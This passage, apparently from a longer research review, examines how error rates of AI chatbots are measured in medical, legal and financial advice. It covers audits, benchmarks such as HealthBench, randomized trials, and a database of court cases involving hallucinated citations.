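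In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave AI search tools passages from news articles and asked them to identify each article, its publisher, its date and its web address. The tools were wrong 60% of the time overall, and Grok was wrong 94% of the time, according to *The Rise of AI Search*. The Next Web reports that Perplexity did best, with an error rate of 37%. The test is useful to publishers who want credit for their work, but people rarely paste in a paragraph to ask where it came from. A tool could fail this test and still answer most questions about the news correctly.

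## Audits of medical answers

In medicine, researchers have graded chatbots' answers and also measured what people did with them, in a randomized trial with members of the public and in working clinics. They report rates of bad answers from about 3% to more than 50%. Much of that variation comes from which questions they chose and which faults they counted.

### Questions written to provoke errors

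One of the highest rates of problematic answers comes from a study that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic (30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly"), according to HealthDay (2026).

Each chatbot got 50 prompts, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, for a total of 250 answers across all the chatbots. According to BMJ Future Health's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), the raters called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to harm or to an ineffective treatment. They also looked for missing information and for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims,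 so an answer could be rated problematic without containing a false statement.

The researchers picked subjects prone to misinformation and designed the prompts to "strain" the models towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If half the prompts were open-ended, 32% of the answers to them were highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed questions. A different mix of prompts would therefore have given a different overall rate for the same chatbots.

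BMJ Future Health also reports that 58% of Grok's answers (29 of 50) were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 such answers for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that quality didn't differ significantly among the five. The 58% is more likely the share of Grok's answers that were either somewhat or highly problematic.

The models were already old when the paper appeared. PsyPost lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022.

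Chatbots also give bad answers to questions that patients would ask. Draelos and colleagues asked four chatbots for medical advice and found that the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, gives examples from a study of the same four chatbots. One answer recommended that infants drink water, and another suggested, without considering the patient's history, that heartburn was probably harmless.

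The editorial also warns of failings in AI search summaries, which people see without choosing to use a chatbot. In the audit of real pregnancy and baby-care searches described earlier, Google's AI Overview was inconsistent with the highlighted snippet on the same page a third of the time.

Newer models may do better, but the audits of them are small. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight (18%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each had four of the eight, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. With only 11 answers per chatbot, finding no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to 24%.

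### Emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for patients, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with written case descriptions that ranged from a sore throat to acute abdominal pain. In 52% of the cases that clinicians considered emergencies, it didn't send the user to the emergency room, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Ranji, a hospital physician who reviewed the study, explains in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that it recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead. He adds that the chatbot's advice was more accurate when the descriptions included vital signs or lab results.

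The 52% applies only to emergencies, so the fault must affect a much smaller share of all health answers. If, for illustration, one health conversation in 100 concerned an emergency, the fault would affect about 0.5% of health conversations. It would barely change an overall error rate, although mistakes in emergencies do the most harm. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people with worrying symptoms may still ask it what to do.

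A grader that checks each claim separately could miss dangerous advice, because every medical fact in an answer can be true while the recommendation is unsafe. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes an asthma case in which the chatbot identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. An audit therefore has to judge the recommendation as well as the claims.

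### Why a HealthBench score isn't an error rate

OpenAI's HealthBench is a benchmark modelled on people's conversations with chatbots about their health. It contains 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic (*Medmarks*, 2026). A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should do or avoid. The model being tested replies to the user's last message, and GPT-4.1 decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible (HTN, 2025).

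Here is an invented rubric for a question about taking ibuprofen for a sprained ankle, with two possible replies:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns people who have ulcers or kidney disease or take blood thinners | 7 | No | Yes |
| Gives a correct dose | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when the ankle needs an X-ray | 4 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 4 | Yes | Yes |
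| Score | 20 | 45% | 100% |

Suppose everything in Reply A is true, while Reply B adds the false claim that ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy. No criterion covers that claim, so Reply B still gets full marks. Real rubrics also subtract points for harmful content, but only for faults that the physicians thought to list.

Benchmark scores and hallucination rates can suggest very different error rates for the same model. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that its medical model scored 65.1 on HealthBench and had a hallucination rate of 3.5%. Treating the missing 34.9 points as errors would give a figure about ten times the hallucination rate.

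A model's score also depends on which conversations and criteria the test includes. In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 32.0 on the full HealthBench benchmark and 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, a subset chosen for difficulty. It scored 88.7 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses 34 criteria that several physicians had validated for critical behaviors such as emergency referrals. None of these scores measures how often GPT-4o told its users something false about their health.

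GPT-6 Astra has a length-adjusted score of 58.3 on HealthBench and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a newer test for clinicians' questions. The adjustment penalizes long replies, which can otherwise gain points by covering everything. Astra's 58.3 therefore can't be compared with the unadjusted 67.2 that gpt-5-thinking got on HealthBench in 2025. Scores also depend on the test's settings, and OpenAI had to revise Astra's HealthBench values 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

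HealthBench Professional uses conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT for Clinicians, about patient care, paperwork and medical research. At least three physicians worked on each rubric, according to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*. About a third of the examples come from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. An analyst who knew each conversation's chance of selection could correct the overrepresentation with weights, but weighting wouldn't make the physicians' deliberate tests representative of ordinary use.

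OpenAI also had physicians answer the same questions, with unlimited time and internet access. Becker's reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that the physicians scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0.

This result is decent evidence that GPT-5.4 can write more thorough answers than a physician does, but it doesn't show that physicians make more factual errors. A doctor who gives a correct answer in two sentences loses points for every rubric item the answer leaves out. On the other hand, OpenAI chose conversations that were difficult for its own models, which should have put the models at a disadvantage. The result is weaker evidence about consultations, in which a doctor can examine the patient and ask questions.

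### When people use the chatbot themselves

Users can end up with the wrong answer even when the model is able to produce the right one. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the best evidence of this, a trial by researchers at the University of Oxford. They gave 1,298 people, selected to represent UK adults, medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to the emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or to join a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

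When the researchers gave the ten scenarios directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in only about a third of cases. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that they chose the right course of action less than 44% of the time and did no better on either measure than the control group, which used the usual alternatives to chatbots.

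Bean and colleagues found that users often didn't know what information to give the chatbot, that small changes in wording produced very different answers, and that replies mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. Some people also misunderstood or ignored the advice, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026). A grader who reads only the chatbot's replies would miss some of these problems.

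| What goes wrong | What a grader finds in the text |
|---|---|
| The user leaves out an important symptom | Often nothing, because the reply fits what the user typed |
| The reply mixes good and bad suggestions | An error if a suggestion is false or unsafe, but nothing if each one is a real possibility |
| A small change in wording changes the advice | An error in one of the conversations, if the grader knows the right answer |
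| The user misreads or ignores good advice | Nothing |

Suppose 100 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot, which names the right condition in 70 of the conversations, and 33 people identify it. A grader would report that 30% of conversations failed, but 67% of users didn't identify the right condition. At least 37 people had it on their screen and didn't choose it.

Better grading can close part of this gap. If a competent adviser would have asked whether the headache came on suddenly, the grader can mark the missing question as a serious omission. HealthBench does something like this by rewarding replies that ask for context. But grading can't show whether users understood a good answer. To find that out, researchers have to ask users what they believe or plan to do after reading it.

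The trial is a limited guide to current use. The participants were acting out scenarios, and people with real symptoms may describe them more fully or take the advice more seriously. The models were also much weaker than those available now. A newer model that asks better questions might help its users more, but a higher benchmark score wouldn't prove that it does, because the models in this trial scored 94.9% and their users still did no better than people without a chatbot.

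### Health answers on live ChatGPT traffic

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The company runs privacy-preserving monitors that flag possible factual problems in this traffic. In June 2026 it reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months.

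This measurement is closer to an everyday medical error rate than any of the audits, because it covers replies that people received to their own questions. But OpenAI published only the change, not the starting rate. The company reports billions of health messages a week, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean at least a million flawed replies a week.

The true improvement could be larger or smaller than 71%, since OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitors are wrong. For example, if the flagged rate fell from 5% to 1.45% and false flags made up one percentage point both times, correctly flagged errors would have fallen from 4% to 0.45%, or by 89%. But if the newer model's mistakes are subtler, the monitors may be missing more of them, which could make the true improvement smaller than 71%.

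OpenAI also compared the model with doctors on conversations it describes as representative, so the results are a better guide to ordinary use than HealthBench Professional. Physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared them with the models' replies. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the physicians. It also found that the model missed warning signs less often and was more likely to ask for needed context. Patients didn't take part, so the comparison can't show whether they would have made better decisions after reading the model's replies.

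### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who aren't physicians but can diagnose and prescribe on their own. Since 2024 they have had a tool called AI Consult, which sends their patient notes to a language model for comment. Researchers have studied it three times, always with GPT-4o as the model.

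In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked the tool for advice. They found hallucinations in 50 of the responses (3.4%). In one, the model interpreted "FGC" in a patient's notes as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition".

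The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), more than twice the 50 that contained hallucinations. Of the 115, 37 raised major safety concerns. Many of the harmful responses recommended an unsuitable medicine or left out an important possible diagnosis. Even if all 50 responses with hallucinations were also harmful, the other 65 harmful responses contained none, so counting only hallucinations would have missed most of the harmful advice.

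The reviewers also found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' own initial notes. The model's 7.8% is not directly comparable, because the clinicians had to question and examine the patient, while the model only had to comment on what they had written. The effect of the advice on care is more informative. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58%), whereas the tool reduced the risk in only 118 of the 547 visits with unsafe notes (22%). Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

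Penda then redesigned the tool to run automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians had to acknowledge the red ones. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had assigned at random to half the clinicians in each clinic. Without knowing which visits had involved the tool, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error.

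The researchers report the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one. Together these give approximate error rates for each group:

| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These rates show that the alternative to a chatbot also makes mistakes, but they depend heavily on who was judging. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error had a kappa of only 0.22. With errors in about half of visits, that means they agreed about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The physicians also judged only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves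 the care.

The same model had a much smaller effect before Penda coached its staff. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% less common with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. Clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. Penda then sped up the software, had colleagues explain its value and showed clinicians how their use of the alerts compared with their peers'. Korom and colleagues argue that this support was essential to the result. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

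A randomized trial followed, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and its main outcome was their health. An expert panel also rated 1,000 of the tool's red-alert outputs and judged 4.2% of them somewhat or fully unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel judged that they were justified in following or departing from it 28.4% of the time. Like the Oxford participants, trained clinicians often failed to make good use of sound advice.

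Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the better notes and treatment plans that the panel saw in the AI group made patients healthier. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

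## Audits of legal and financial answers

Anyone with a legal database can check whether a case cited by a chatbot exists. Checking whether the case supports the chatbot's point takes longer and usually requires a lawyer. Published error rates for legal AI differ partly because some auditors check only whether the cases exist.

### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

The best-known legal audit, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, spring 2024), tested three tools that lawyers pay for: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Each tool searches a legal library and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer.

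The team publicly registered 202 questions before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

A response counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its point. For example, a correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would count as a hallucination if the tool cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. With no citation, the same answer would count as incomplete. The last column is calculated from the others.

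| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI seems as reliable as Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, which gave Westlaw more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis had kept the same error rate per word but written answers as long as Westlaw's, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination, assuming errors are independent. Length could therefore explain roughly half the gap between their hallucination rates.

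Checking only that the cited case exists would have missed many of the errors. One Westlaw answer stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

The first version of the study didn't include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company then complained in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a job it wasn't meant for, and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. Thomson Reuters soon gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis.

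Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included types of question it rarely or never sees, an objection Google also made to SimpleQA. But unusual questions don't explain the poor results, because the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions and less accurate on the kinds of question lawyers ask at work. The reply includes neither the test questions nor a definition of accuracy, so readers can't check the 90% figure.

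In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis said it had promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, not that its answers were perfect. That promise would hold even if the tool linked to real cases but misdescribed them.

Magesh and colleagues reported the same range of 17% to 33% in the 2025 peer-reviewed version. The range still appears in new papers, such as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), although it describes products from spring 2024.

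### Newer tests of legal answers

The closest successor is *VLAIR*, from October 2025, by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Vals put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. The four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

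Alexi reports that it scored 80% for accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers. Vals's accuracy criterion requires an answer with no incorrect elements. If the scores are the percentages of answers that met this criterion, about 20% of Alexi's answers and 29% of the lawyers' contained a mistake.

The published Vals results include neither Lexis nor Westlaw, so they don't show whether either has improved. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), key companies stayed out, and at least one took part but didn't want its results made public. If companies can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published average will be too high.

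In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors are independent, a hallucination rate of 6.57% per citation means about half of documents contain at least one hallucinated citation, compared with 13% at the 1.23% rate.

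Liu and colleagues counted a citation as bad only if the case doesn't exist or its name and reference don't match, so the true share of bad citations is higher. But they modelled their prompts on court filings in which AI had already invented citations, so ordinary legal questions may produce fewer bad ones. The test also predates the current default models.

### Court decisions about invented citations

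Court records show errors that chatbot users didn't catch. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and it doesn't try to cover all fake citations.

The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

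The quarterly counts for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. That may be right, but recent quarters also look low because decisions take time to reach the database. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases listed on October 10, and the database gained 150 more in the next six weeks. Only 117 cases have been counted for the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier quarters.

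Sources differ even on the number of known cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while the legal database Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

### Why the database doesn't give an error rate

The database supplies a numerator, the number of known cases, but no denominator. Several unknown quantities determine how many cases it contains:

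cases listed = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × chance that someone notices × chance that the court writes about it × chance that Charlotin finds the decision

The table shows what share of AI-assisted filings would contain invented material under different assumptions, if there were 1,400 listed cases in a year. That is close to the 1,390 for 2026 so far.

| AI-assisted filings | If 10% of bad filings lead to a listed case | If 1% do |
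|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.4% | 14% |
| 10 million | 0.14% | 1.4% |

The same 1,400 cases are consistent with error rates that differ by a factor of 100. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, divides the known US cases by roughly 200 million filings, which gives a tiny rate. Clio warns that this calculation leaves out errors nobody caught and includes filings written without AI, both of which make the rate too low.

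The database can't show who makes the most errors either. Vaquill counted 885 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made. Lee (2026) gives the same warning in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* about a British collection in which 64% of entries involve people without a lawyer.

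The lawyer cases also can't be used to rank chatbots, because the court record names a tool in only 117 of the 587. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may be named most often only because more people use it.

*The New Pro Se* (2026) used writing style to estimate how many self-represented people's complaints AI had helped to draft, which is part of the denominator for an error rate. In two broad categories of US federal case, the share was 13.9% of complaints not written on standard forms, after subtracting the rate at which the method flags complaints from before generative AI. Across federal civil cases, the share of plaintiffs representing themselves also rose, from 11.3% to 16.9%. This increase could add cases to Charlotin's database even if chatbots' error rates stayed the same.

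Researchers could estimate the share of filings that contain invented citations by drawing a random sample from court dockets and looking up every citation. Doing the same for filings from before ChatGPT would show how often people make such mistakes unaided. If 0.5% of filings contained an invented citation, a sample of about 3,000 would give a margin of error of a quarter of a percentage point.

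*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar check of 111 million references in 2.5 million science papers. It produced a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of these errors, so a list of known cases would have badly understated the problem.

People would still have to confirm any errors that an automated checker flagged in a sample of court filings. The best checker in Liu and colleagues' study used GPT-5 and caught 84% of the faults that the researchers had planted in legal briefs, but its published scores imply that only about 41% of its flags were correct. That share would probably be lower in real filings, because about a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty, which is probably more than in real filings.

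The result would be an error rate for filings rather than for chatbots. If lawyers remove nine out of ten invented citations before filing, the chatbot's rate is ten times the rate in court records.

### The study in which chatbots failed 57% of the time

In September 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots get most financial questions wrong. The claim comes from *Artificial Authority*, a report by Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms. These firms compete with free chatbots for clients, so Saturn benefits if people distrust the chatbots. Saturn's interest doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a good reason to examine the scoring closely.

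Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, on topics including debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. Randall doesn't say how Saturn chose the questions or suggest that they came from a sample of real conversations. The 17 current models passed 43% of the time on average.

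An answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so it could fail without containing a false statement. Incomplete answers made up at least 55.5% of the failures, while 6.1% involved invented rules and another 2.3% involved outdated guidance.

These shares allow a rough estimate of how many answers contained something false. If each failure belongs to one category and the incomplete answers were otherwise correct, at most 25% of answers did (57% × 44.5%). If only the invented and outdated rules were false, about 5% did (57% × 8.4%). Some omissions, such as leaving out a tax deadline, matter as much as false statements, but "wrong 57% of the time" misdescribes the result. GPT-5.2's rate of under 1% on finance and tax doesn't necessarily conflict with the 57%, because it is a share of claims and excludes omissions.

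Models failed 46% of the easiest questions and 88% of the hardest, which combined several tax rules and required precise figures.

The 57% figure also gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. The best free model, GPT-5.6 Luna at its maximum setting, failed 56% of the time.

### People without a lawyer or adviser

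A US lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its citations, whichever tool supplied them. The 587 lawyer cases show that this duty doesn't prevent every error, but it gives lawyers a strong reason to check, and they usually have access to the databases they need. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice has no such duty and often can't use those databases.

Errors that mislead tenants or benefit claimants are less likely to appear in court records. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they can't appeal a benefits decision, they may never appeal, and then no judge will write about the mistake.

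Lay people's questions also differ from those in legal tests. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that what people write when they represent themselves differs significantly from what a lawyer would submit, so a model's benchmark score can give these users false confidence. A tenant, for example, may leave out the date on the notice, whereas a lawyer would know which facts matter and which court's rules apply.

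The evidence on lay users consists mostly of small tests and indirect measures. For *Can AI replace financial advice?*, the British consumer group Which? put 15 common personal finance questions to five AI products. TechRound reports that Which? has found ChatGPT saying travel insurance is mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, which is untrue for UK residents who don't need a visa. It also reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity, when asked about tax refunds, linked to both the free government service and companies that often charge high fees. These examples show what can go wrong, but 15 questions are too few for a useful error rate.

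*The New Pro Se* found that courts were more likely to dismiss complaints that showed signs of AI drafting, and found no evidence that self-represented people were winning more often. This doesn't prove that AI made the complaints worse, because the people who filed them were disproportionately first-time filers, and some may have had weak cases that they wouldn't have brought without a chatbot.

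Of these studies, only the field test of a Korean financial chatbot measured errors in answers to questions that ordinary users had asked for themselves. Researchers could start with the 1,367 real conversations with legal content in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*. They could replay the ones about housing, benefits and tax with current chatbots, and have specialists in each field check the answers against the law where the user lives.
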